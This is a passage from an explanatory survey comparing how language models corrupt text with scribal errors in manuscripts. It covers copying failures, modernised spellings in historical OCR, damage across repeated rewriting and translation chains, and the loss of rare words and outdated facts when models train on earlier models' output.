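In another experiment, which used Qwen3.6-plus instead of DeepSeek, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models failed more often when fewer symbols were changed and more exact repeats remained.

They explain this by the way a model finds the next symbol to copy. It could go by position and fetch the 500th symbol of the source when it is about to write the 500th symbol of the copy. But the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string, and the models' usual way of encoding position works best with fixed distances. The alternative is to match the local context:

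1. Take the last few symbols written so far.
2. Find the same sequence in the source.
3. See which symbol follows it there.
4. Write that symbol and start again.

Suppose the source is 0110100111 and the model has copied the first nine digits, 011010011. The last three, 011, occur twice in the source, followed by 0 at the start and by 1 near the end. The next digit should be 1, but a model that matches only those three digits could copy the 0 instead. Matching four digits, 0011, would solve the problem because that sequence occurs only once. If long stretches of the source repeat, though, even a long match fits several places.

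Wen and colleagues found signs of both methods in small models that they trained to copy. When a copy went wrong, the model was drawing on the right place in the source but also on wrong places nearby, spaced at regular intervals. They also proved that a two-layer model can copy by position, so the models probably rely on matching because of their training, not because they lack capacity. As a remedy, they gave each symbol a row and a column, so that each symbol of the source is directly above its copy. With this change, a fairly small model copied one of the repetitive kinds of string made from two symbols almost perfectly.

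Wen and colleagues don't mention scribes, but the cause they describe resembles that of eye-skip, since a scribe also found the place again by looking for the last words written. The comparison is limited because the test strings were artificial and repeated themselves much more than ordinary prose usually does. Because only whole strings were scored, the results also don't show whether the models skipped or repeated text, as scribes did.

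Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, separates losing one's place from other mistakes. He had seven smaller models copy a text of random words while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. He lists skipping a fragment and returning to lines already written as ways a model can lose its place, and these match the omissions and doublings in manuscripts. He also cites a study of GPT-4o translating computer programs from one language to another, in which the model left out substantial fragments in 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and in 47.4% of excerpts of about 700 lines.

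Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random strings of letters almost flawlessly but make mistakes on long runs of one letter. According to Kutomanov, when Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 a string of 300 identical characters, it wrote 79,984 of them in one case and 224 in another. Random letters are about as unexpected as text can be, so unusual text alone doesn't cause copying errors. FaithC4 supports this, since Qwen3-VL-4B restored scrambled words but not random ones. A model seems to replace an unusual word only when a familiar alternative is close to it.

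### Keeping a model to its source

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested exact copying on more practical material. They asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, computer code and made-up security keys. DeepSeek V4 Pro got the contract clauses exactly right in only 56% of cases, but that task also required finding the right clause and putting it into a set format, so not every failure was a copying mistake.

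The models typically erred by either writing a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage or continuing past the end. In one random key, a model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". The models usually scored the correct token far above any other, and most errors occurred where the correct token and another token had nearly equal scores.

To reduce these errors, Zhang, Gao and colleagues developed CopyGen, a small add-on for *copy-constrained decoding*. It changes decoding, the step in which a program picks tokens from the model's scores, and leaves the model itself unchanged. When the latest output matches part of the source, CopyGen proposes copying a longer stretch, checks it token by token, and accepts it up to the first token that fails. It can also slightly raise or lower the score of the source's next token. On three small open models, the average share of exact copies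 rose from 51.9% to 70.3%.

Stricter control didn't work as well. A method that allowed the model to write only what could continue the source scored 51.6%, about the same as no control. Copying the longest matching stretch scored 26.3%. Such rules don't determine where the requested passage should start and stop. Training the three models on the copying tasks corrected much of the failure. It raised the average to 91.3%, more than any of these methods, and to 95.2% with CopyGen added.

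### Old spelling in historical documents

Transcribing historical documents is the closest test of trivialisation, because the strange words are often what the author or printer intended. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the vision-language model Qwen with TrOCR, a program built for character recognition, on about 10,000 lines of English print from the eighteenth century onward. They had trained both to keep the original spelling, but Qwen still wrote "Ancient" for "Antient" and "employ" for "imploy". It also changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced" and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains".

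The overall comparison is less dramatic than these examples. The two systems modernised old forms at similar rates, excluding the long *s*, an old letter that looks like an *f*. TrOCR mostly split joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar", whereas Qwen also changed spellings. Qwen still got fewer characters wrong in total, 0.6% compared with 1.05% for TrOCR.

*Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) reports that modern spelling was also a typical error in Claude's transcriptions of the German in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Estonian-German dictionaries. Claude also corrected a printer's mistake in the Estonian, writing *höbbe-keed* ("silver chain") where the book has *höble-keed*.

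Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, studied typewritten papers from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They told the models to preserve the spelling, but Qwen 3.6 corrected *avejas*, a misspelling of *abejas* ("bees"), while leaving *permamentes*, a misspelling of *permanentes* ("permanent"). Like this typist, Latin copyists confused *b* and *v*. Another system, Surya, made fewer corrections but often read unclear Spanish words as English ones, presumably because it had seen more English in training.

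Some changes altered the facts. Models replaced clearly legible names with other people's names and added names to lists. Where the page was unreadable, most models made up plausible words, although Gardella and colleagues had told them to mark such places as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same spot.

Language models can also make a text look older than it is. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages of eighteenth-century Russian print. In 59% of files, GPT-4o added letters that Peter the Great's reform of the alphabet had already abolished. An editor who preferred the harder reading would be misled, because the older-looking letter is the model's mistake. Learned copyists made a similar change when they rewrote plain Latin in a more refined style. The models may have written old Russian as it usually looks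 in their training text, and much of the old Russian there may have been older than these books.

Levchenko also measured how well the models kept the letters typical of the period. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.8% of these wrong, compared with 3.4% of all characters, and Llama 4 Scout got 42% wrong, compared with 16%. Both models made errors on these letters more than two and a half times as often as on characters overall, though not all of the errors are modernisations.

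A more accurate transcription can also be more misleading. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a difficult 161-word court case that the team's own model transcribed with 24 errors. Gemini's corrections reduced the number of errors to 10, but the three medievalists on the team thought the corrected version might mislead researchers where the rougher one would not, presumably because its errors were harder to spot.

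### How much depends on the model

Lee and colleagues argue that models with more knowledge of language rewrite more. That explains the gap between traditional programs and most vision-language models, but not the results for Gemini 3 Flash. Although it is a general model, it did about as well as the traditional programs on English pages, and none of its errors restored a scrambled word. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, restored very few. Size doesn't explain the difference either. When Lee and colleagues compared versions of Qwen from 0.8 to 30 billion parameters, the larger ones were generally more accurate on clean pages, but the damage from scrambling didn't steadily rise or fall with size. The training method probably matters more.

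Gemini 3 Flash was less reliable in Korean, where the alterations raised its error rate by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 in English. A scrambled word is also a different test from an old spelling. The historian Mark Humphries tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro on English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. His test set, described in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, has 50 documents in dozens of hands, about 10,000 words in total. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, he reports that the model matched expert human typists. Its remaining errors were largely corrections of the writers' punctuation, capitals and spelling. As models misread fewer letters, such corrections may become a larger share of their remaining errors.

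*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with research assistants at transcribing German patent lists from 1877 to 1918. The model's text was closer to the correct version in 27 of 41 files, although in one patent it replaced *Versteinung* ("petrification") with *Verkoksung* ("coking"). Humphries later reported in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* that using disagreements between models and having people check the results cut meaningful errors by a further 80%, to almost none.

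## What happens to a text that models rewrite many times?

Models usually get nearly all of a text right when they only have to transcribe or repeat it. In a rewriting chain they have to edit, translate or paraphrase it, and each faulty version becomes the source for the next. Researchers have run such chains for up to 500 steps. The texts typically lost facts and shifted in tone, and how much depended on the model, the kind of text and the instructions.

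### Edits that should cancel out

Damage in a chain of edits is hard to measure because edits are supposed to change the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) solved this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using edits that can be reversed. In one example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense. In a fresh session, the model gets only those files and has to merge them back into one, in date order, which would reproduce the original if it made no errors in either step.

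Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 such test cases from 52 kinds of work, including programming, crystallography, cookery and music notation. Each of 19 models made ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, always continuing from its own last version. A program then extracted the content of the result and compared it with the original, so damaged content lowers the score but harmless rewording doesn't. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower it.

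The table shows eight of the 19 models. The "constant rate" column gives each model's calculated final score, assuming every round trip did as much proportional damage as the first. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Score after 20 at a constant rate | Runs with a large single loss |
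|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 35.8 | 6 | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 35.5 | 14 | 86% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | under 1 | 96% |

All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average. A model's score after the first round trip did not predict its final score well. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly equal scores after the first round trip but finished 16 points apart.

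The damage also slowed down. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 94.2% in its first round trip, and ten round trips at that rate would have left about 55%, but it kept 73.1%. This is probably because large losses became less common. Round trips that lose at least 10 points account for about 80% of all the damage, and Opus had one of these in 13.7% of runs on the first round trip. At a constant risk, about 77% of runs would have had one by the end, but only half did. Some documents are probably harder for a given model than others, so the hard ones are damaged early and the rest hold up well, and a badly damaged document also has less left to lose.

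Slower damage still accumulated when Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4's score fell from 79.7 after 10 interactions to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

### Which documents survive best

Models preserved Python code best. Of the 19 models, 17 kept at least 98% of it after 20 interactions, and it was the only kind of document that most models preserved this well. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 kinds. Models also did fairly well on database files, descriptions of molecules and records of chess games, and worse on recipes, fiction, earnings statements and music notation. This may be partly because developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and such problems are easier to create for code than for prose.

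Documents with a lot of repetition and a clear structure did better than those with a varied vocabulary. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for exact copying, where repeated stretches made models lose their place. But their test strings contained almost no cues except repetition, whereas a database file has names and labels that mark each place.

Final scores were also lower for longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. By default, each test case included related documents that the task didn't require. Without them, GPT 5.4 ended at 77.8 instead of 71.5.

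Weaker models mostly deleted content, which was also the most common error among New Testament copyists. The strongest models mostly kept the content but made mistakes in it. This loses less of the text but is perhaps more dangerous, because a reader is more likely to notice a missing section than an altered figure.

A model with suitable tools can change one line of a document and leave the rest alone, as a corrector does with a manuscript. But when Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, all four did worse with them, by 6 points on average. The models still wrote out many files themselves, and the tools gave them more text to read.

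Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* stresses that this set-up was basic and that the benchmark is a stress test. Commercial systems can add checks between steps. However, the models made only part of the edit in about one step in six. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

There seem to be no published scores for models released since the study. Newer models would probably score higher, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 (GPT 4o) to 71.5 (GPT 5.4) in 16 months.

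### Translating there and back

Translation chains work similarly, except that the steps are less exactly reversible. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. After each round trip, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked how many of the new version's statements the original supported.

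One of the original texts reports a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. After two round trips, the story was nearly intact. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 for dropping a large rock. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After 100, the compensation went to a small car.

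The intermediate language made a big difference. News articles lost facts about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this was because the models had seen less Thai in training, though Thai also differs from English much more than French does. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that larger models, too, are much less accurate in languages with little training text than in those with plenty.

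Chains that passed through both French and Thai, with a model picked at random for each step, did even worse. After ten rounds, the original supported only about 6% of the statements, and after 100 rounds about 4%. The decline slowed because almost no supported statements were left.

Telling the model not to add, omit or alter any detail helped, and so did lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. With the temperature near zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at the highest setting tested it kept falling.

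### From tentative to certain

Repeated rewriting can also change how certain a text sounds. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 round-trip translations, with 17 combinations of languages and models. Hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" became rarer. Evidential markers, which indicate where a claim comes from, became more common, as did factive markers such as "reveal", which treat the claim as true. The articles also became more formal, with more nouns made from verbs and fewer active sentences. Passive phrases that name who did something, such as "by the council", declined especially fast. A sentence without such a phrase still reads well, but the reader isn't told who acted.

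Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found the same tendency in paraphrases of single sentences. In one radiology report, a lung disease was a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but in Qwen3 8B's paraphrase it was the cause. Most of the five models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

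These figures depend on another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which picked the more certain of two sentences. People agree only loosely on such questions, but the model's answers were closer to the human consensus than the average person's were.

People inflate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings are stated more strongly as people pass them on through the media. The bias is also too weak to reveal much about any one sentence. An editor who has a hedged and an unhedged version of a sentence, and no other evidence, could put the odds that the hedged one came first at only 1.5 or 2 to 1.

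Always picking the likeliest token kept the facts stable in the translation chains, but it made this problem worse. A chain can therefore quickly settle on a version that is more confident than the original.

### Attractors

A text that keeps changing in the same direction may approach a form where it stops changing. If different starting texts drift towards the same form, that form is called an *attractor*. The term comes from research on how culture spreads among people, which often uses a version of the telephone game. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to six models. They started from 20 texts and ran chains of 50 steps. At each step, the model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The researchers measured the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (roughly, rudeness) of every version.

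They then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value. In an invented example, if the final length is 300 characters plus 0.4 times the initial length, a text of 1,000 characters ends at 700 and one of 200 ends at 380. After another 50 steps, they would be at 580 and 452. Both are approaching the attractor's position, 500, which is the only length the formula leaves unchanged (300 + 0.4 × 500 = 500). The attractor's strength is 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6. At strength 1, the starting text would make no difference to the end result, and at strength 0 there would be no pull toward the attractor.

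Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and texts quickly became almost entirely polite. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it.

A single position can mislead, however. The Llama models' texts ended up in two separate clusters of positivity, so a value between the two would describe few texts.

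The closest thing to an attractor in manuscripts is a text that copyists knew by heart. The copyists of Codex Claromontanus knew the Vulgate this well and often wrote its wording in place of the older Latin. Other Latin versions of Paul's letters would presumably also have drifted toward the Vulgate as they copied them, whatever their original wording.

### When rewriting adds variety

It would be natural to expect that repeated rewriting makes texts more alike. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that it can do the opposite. (A process is *Markovian* if each step depends only on the current state, as when a copyist has one exemplar and knows nothing of earlier copies.)

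In one study, models rephrased the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news stories, usually 50 times. When the models always picked the most likely token, they soon repeated an earlier sentence and got stuck in a loop. The wordings in the loop depended on the model. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama 3.1 8B got into a similar loop with "The story commences" and "The narrative begins".

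With random sampling, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 24 to 31 different versions of a sentence in 50 steps and 104 to 163 in 500. At least two-thirds of the chains were still producing new versions in the last 50 steps. But a typical chain spent an estimated 62 to 74% of its time on about ten sentences that it kept returning to.

Variety in wording can rise or fall, depending on the starting text and the model. It falls if a model rewrites both "commences" and "starts" as "begins", and rises if the model rewrites the same sentence in different ways. Geng and colleagues contrast repeated rewriting with model collapse, which comes from retraining.

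A text can gain variants while losing its original wording. If Tobler was right about the *Life of Saint Alexis*, copyists replaced the poet's word *per* with various other words, and *per* disappeared from every copy.

### Compared with a line of manuscripts

Paraphrase and translation chains, unlike scribal copying, call for new wording at every step, so part of the drift comes from the task. The experiments support this, since looser tasks had stronger attractors and stricter instructions preserved more facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed the certainty of more scientific sentences when rewriting them as newspaper copy (75%) than when paraphrasing them (48%).

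Perhaps the clearest comparison between transcribing and editing comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which transcribed clean English pages almost perfectly but lost 24% of the content in its first DELEGATE-52 round trip. That loss was an error, since the instructions were meant to restore the original. The two measures are different, but the gap is so large that the difficulty must lie mostly in the editing. The task is like asking a scribe to rearrange a chronicle by subject, then put it back in date order using only the rearranged copy.

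The chains in these experiments are also long compared with those behind most manuscripts. The known line from the late antique copy of Lucretius to Niccolò Niccoli's transcript has at least six copyings over about a thousand years. The early steps of a chain are therefore a better match for most manuscripts than the fiftieth or hundredth. The lorry driver's story was still recognisable after two steps.

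Finally, many manuscripts had correctors. In Codex Sinaiticus, they repaired most of the omissions that Wilson counted. In these experiments, nothing checked each new version against an earlier one and repaired it before the next step, so losses remained unless a later rewrite happened to undo them.

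## What is lost when models train on the output of earlier models?

Repeated rewriting wears away a particular text, while repeated training on model output shrinks the range of words, constructions and facts that the newest model can produce. In experiments that added little or no human writing back into the training data, rare items disappeared first. Chance alone explains much of that loss, and a short calculation predicts it well. The models' bias toward certain outputs explains some of the rest. Models can also pass on a fact accurately and still be wrong because it has since become outdated.

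### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They started with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. They trained OPT-125m further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole chain five times.

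They tracked *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Training on the real articles had lowered the perplexity of unseen articles from 115 to 34. Along the chain it rose by 20 to 28 points, so the later models had lost much, but not all, of what the first model learned from the real articles.

Given a passage about the builders of English church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant account of Revival churches. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because the later samples were so repetitive, Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but that doubled the perplexity.

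Later models in the chain produced more and more text that the first model would have given a high probability, and also some that it would almost never have produced. The method of generating text probably contributed to the first trend. Shumailov and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, so their chain favoured common wording from the start.

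"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" names three causes of collapse. Each model trains on a finite sample, may be unable to represent the language exactly, and learns through a training procedure that has its own biases. Only the error from the finite sample shrinks as the sample grows.

### How a word can vanish by chance

A word can be lost even if a model learns perfectly, because the sample drawn from the model is finite. Suppose a corpus of 30,000 tokens contains a certain word once, and a model has learned exactly how often each word occurs. If someone samples 30,000 tokens from the model, each draw misses the word with probability 29,999/30,000, so the chance that every draw misses it is (29,999/30,000)^30,000, or about 0.37. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general formula (1 − p)^M, where p is the word's frequency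 and M is the number of tokens in the sample.

Suppose a word occurs once in a long text, and a model that only counts words is trained on that text and generates another of the same length. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text, a 37% chance of appearing once, and a 26% chance of appearing twice or more. It still occurs once on average, so any loss is due to chance. But this kind of model can't produce a word it has never seen. If each later model trains on the previous one's output, a word that has disappeared can return only through text from another source, whereas a word that has become rarer may recover by chance.

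Biologists call this process *neutral drift*, the chance loss of rare variants when each generation is a finite sample of the last. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to rare surnames dying out in small villages even though the names carry no disadvantage, and notes that several research groups had independently recognised model collapse as a case of drift.

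The table gives the probability that a word survives, based on its initial count, and follows the calculation in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024). A word that starts with c occurrences survives with a probability of about 1 − e^(−cg), where g is 1 for the first generation. For each later generation, g is 1 − e^(−g) calculated from the previous value, which gives 0.63 for the second generation and 0.47 for the third.

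| Occurrences at the start | Survives 1 generation | Survives 3 generations | Survives 12 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 86% | 61% | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| 10 | almost certain | 99% | 77% |

The average count doesn't change, so the 14% of words occurring once that survive 12 generations must by then occur about seven times on average. Drift by itself therefore leaves roughly the same amount of rare vocabulary but fewer different words, each repeated more often, whereas trivialisation replaces rare words with common ones.

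The calculation also shows that drift is slow in a large corpus. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the time a chain takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred at the start. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1's, a word that makes up one token in ten million occurs about 1.5 million times, and drift would take about a million generations to remove it. Drift is a risk only for things that occur a handful of times, such as a fact that appears on just three web pages.

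Phrases are more likely to be lost than words, because any particular phrase is rarer than the words in it. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, studied which word follows a given context, such as a phrase. If a chain of models trains only on synthetic text, eventually the same word always follows that context. If the context occurs 20 times in each generation's text and the possible next words start out equally likely, their bounds imply that this takes between 20 and about 380 generations on average, and their simulations suggest that the lower end is more realistic. A word's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial probability, so the usual word normally remains, but occasionally an unusual one does.

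Riis trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before, starting from the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle. Each model predicted a word from the two before it. When a pair of words had dropped out of the corpus, the model predicted the next word from only the one before it. The text remained passable from one word to the next but became more generic.

### Twelve generations of Darwin and Melville

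Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained *word trigram* models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick* to find out how much of the loss in a real chain is due to chance. These models count how often each word follows the two before it and combine this with counts for shorter contexts. They are crude, but a researcher can list exactly what they contain. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens, all sampled from the generation before. Le ran each chain five times for 12 generations and defined rare words as those outside the 1,000 most frequent in the book.

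The Darwin chain kept 20% of its rare words and the Melville chain 18%. The models' perplexity on human text rose 7.7-fold in the Darwin chain and 4.1-fold in the Melville chain. A sample from the first Darwin model begins "i cannot see that a genus become fitted", which is close to English. One from the twelfth generation reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

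Le then predicted these results without a language model, by drawing 30,000 words at random in proportion to their counts in one generation's corpus, then repeating the draw with the counts from each new sample. The method has no adjustable parameters. For the twelfth generation it gave 20% and 18%, the same as the trained models. In every generation and every mixture with human text that Le tried, the prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual share. The results also fall between the table's figures for words that start with one occurrence (14%) and with two (25%), as expected if most rare words in so small a corpus occur only once or twice.

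For trigram models, then, chance accounts for nearly all the loss of rare words. Neural networks add errors of their own. Le trained a small network from scratch in each generation to write Darwin's text letter by letter. After six generations, only 4% of the rare words remained, mainly because the network misspelled most of them in the first generation. The copyists of Codex Claromontanus made similar errors in Greek.

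Networks can also lose variety more slowly than chance predicts. Gilestro tested several kinds on artificial data whose true frequencies were known. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. This slowed the loss of variety but also kept false items in circulation, so counting the surviving items overstated how much of the original variety remained. A network that generates images instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from 30 kinds of output to one within 15 generations. Gilestro could reproduce either behaviour by adding one setting to the drift calculation.

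### Why a pretrained model lost less

Le also used OPT-125m and Wikipedia text but changed the 2024 design. The models sampled at random instead of searching for the most probable wording, and they generated text without a human passage to continue, which kept human text out of the prompts. Each generation trained on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. After ten generations on synthetic text alone, the perplexity of human text rose from 47 to 102.

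The chain kept 59% of its rare words, whereas drift predicted only 33%. It lost slightly more than predicted in the first generation, keeping 75% rather than 78%, but much less afterwards. Some rare words must therefore have come from somewhere other than the previous model's text, probably the pretrained model. Every generation started again from Meta's original parameters, which were trained on a body of human writing far larger than each generation's 256,000-token corpus.

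Le tested this explanation with 20,700 abstracts of research papers on language technology, all written after Meta had collected OPT's training data. Some chains restarted from the pretrained parameters in every generation, while others continued training from the previous generation's parameters. In both designs, 30% of the training text was *fresh text*, meaning text written by people. Le compared these chains with one that trained only on fresh text.

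The restarting chains typically gave rare words a probability about 38% lower than the comparison chain did, and frequent words a probability about 19% lower. The inheriting chains gave rare words a probability about 56% lower. Their gap was still widening in the last generations, while the gap for the restarting chains had levelled off. This supports the idea that the pretrained parameters act as a reserve, which a chain wears down if it never goes back to them. A learned copyist had a similar reserve, since he could restore a word his exemplar had lost if he knew it from other books.

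The rare-word figures for OPT are an indirect test of the drift prediction, because they count words in the text that each model wrote for the next and don't measure what the model has learned. The test on the research abstracts is more direct, because it measures how well the model predicts rare words in human writing. But it had only four runs per design, and a model of 125 million parameters is a weak guide to how large a reserve a modern model has.

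### What a chain keeps when the world changes

So far the source of human text has stayed the same. In another experiment, the fresh text came from a window of 3,000 sentences that moved through Darwin and then Melville, so new words kept arriving and old ones leaving. With 30% fresh text, the models' share of the current window's rare words fell from 81% when the window stood still to 70% when it moved to entirely new text each generation. The drift calculation again matched the results to within 0.01. The synthetic text lacked the new words, but moving from Darwin to Melville didn't make anything in Darwin false.

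Facts are different, because they can stop being true. Le uses one formula for both problems. In each generation, a model can learn a fact from the fresh text or, failing that, from the synthetic text, provided that the previous model had it right and that it is still true. In the long run, the share of facts that the chain has right settles at:

**q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))**

- **q\*** is the share of facts that the latest model has right once the chain has settled.
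- **φ** (phi) is the chance that the fresh text supplies a given fact. It isn't the same as the share of fresh text. On Darwin, when 30% of the corpus was fresh, that part alone contained 40% as many rare words as the whole first corpus.
- **σ** (sigma) is the chance that the synthetic text passes on a fact that the previous model had right.
- **u** is the chance that the fact changes between one generation and the next.

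Suppose there are 1,000 facts, φ is 0.3, σ is 0.8 and u is 0.1. Then (1 − φ)σ(1 − u) is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504. So q* is 0.3 / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.605, and the chain settles at about 605 correct facts.

If one model has 605 of the 1,000 facts right, the next model will too. It gets 300 facts from the fresh text. Of the other 700, the previous model had 60.5% right, or about 423. The synthetic text passes on 80% of those, about 339, and 90% of these are still true, about 305. Adding the 300 gives 605 again.

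Changing one number at a time separates the two kinds of loss. If facts never changed, the chain would settle at about 682 correct facts, and copying would have lost the other 318. If copying were perfect but a tenth of the facts changed in each generation, it would settle at about 811, and the other 189 would be out of date. Without facts from fresh text, the chain would eventually have no correct facts unless copying were perfect and facts never changed.

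### Faithful copies of outdated facts

To test the formula, Le made up 2,000 names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text gave each person's city in sentences such as "X lives in Y", and mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a set probability, and the fresh text always gave the current city. The model was again OPT-125m, trained in chains of ten generations. In some chains, each generation started from the pretrained parameters, and in others it started from the previous generation's parameters.

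Le then asked each model where everyone lived and counted an answer as outdated if it named a city where that person used to live. The table shows the averages for generations six to ten in chains with 30% fresh text. The last column is for chains trained only on fresh text, in which at most 3% of answers were outdated.

| People who move in each generation | Restart: right | Restart: outdated | Inherit: right | Inherit: outdated | Fresh text only: right |
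|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moved, the inheriting chains did best, even better than chains trained only on fresh text, because each generation kept what it had inherited and learned more from its training text. When many people moved, some of the inherited information became outdated and caused errors. At the highest rate of moving, 21% of the inheriting chains' answers were outdated, nearly a third of all their wrong answers. They were still more accurate than the restarting chains, but their lead had shrunk by almost two-thirds.

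This seems to contradict the experiment with research abstracts, in which restarting did better. The difference is probably due to the pretraining data. It included most ordinary words, so going back to the pretrained model restored them. It included nothing about the 2,000 invented people, so restarting erased whatever earlier generations had learned about them.

The formula worked well for the restarting chains, except for the people mentioned most often. Le estimated φ and σ from chains in which nobody moved, set u to the known rate of moving, and then predicted the shares of right and outdated answers. These predictions were off by 1 to 2.5 percentage points on average for people who came up only occasionally, but sometimes by as much as 70 points for the 200 people mentioned most often. The models hardly forgot these 200 people when nobody moved, so Le could not tell φ and σ apart. The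 formula also described the inheriting chains poorly, because fresh text overwrites old facts inside a model's parameters and the formula assumes that copying happens only through text.

An outdated answer of this kind isn't a copying error. If a scribe perfectly copies a list of a town's officers from a century-old register, the copy can still be wrong about who holds office now. An editor trying to recover what the register said wants such a copy, but people who ask a chatbot where someone lives want the current address. They can't tell from the spelling or style of an answer that it is outdated.

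### Which forms disappear first

Drift can explain how a word disappears, but not how a form that nobody used replaces it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found such replacements in chains run with two larger models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next model started from the same pretrained parameters and trained on those passages. Each chain had ten generations, and each set-up was run five times.

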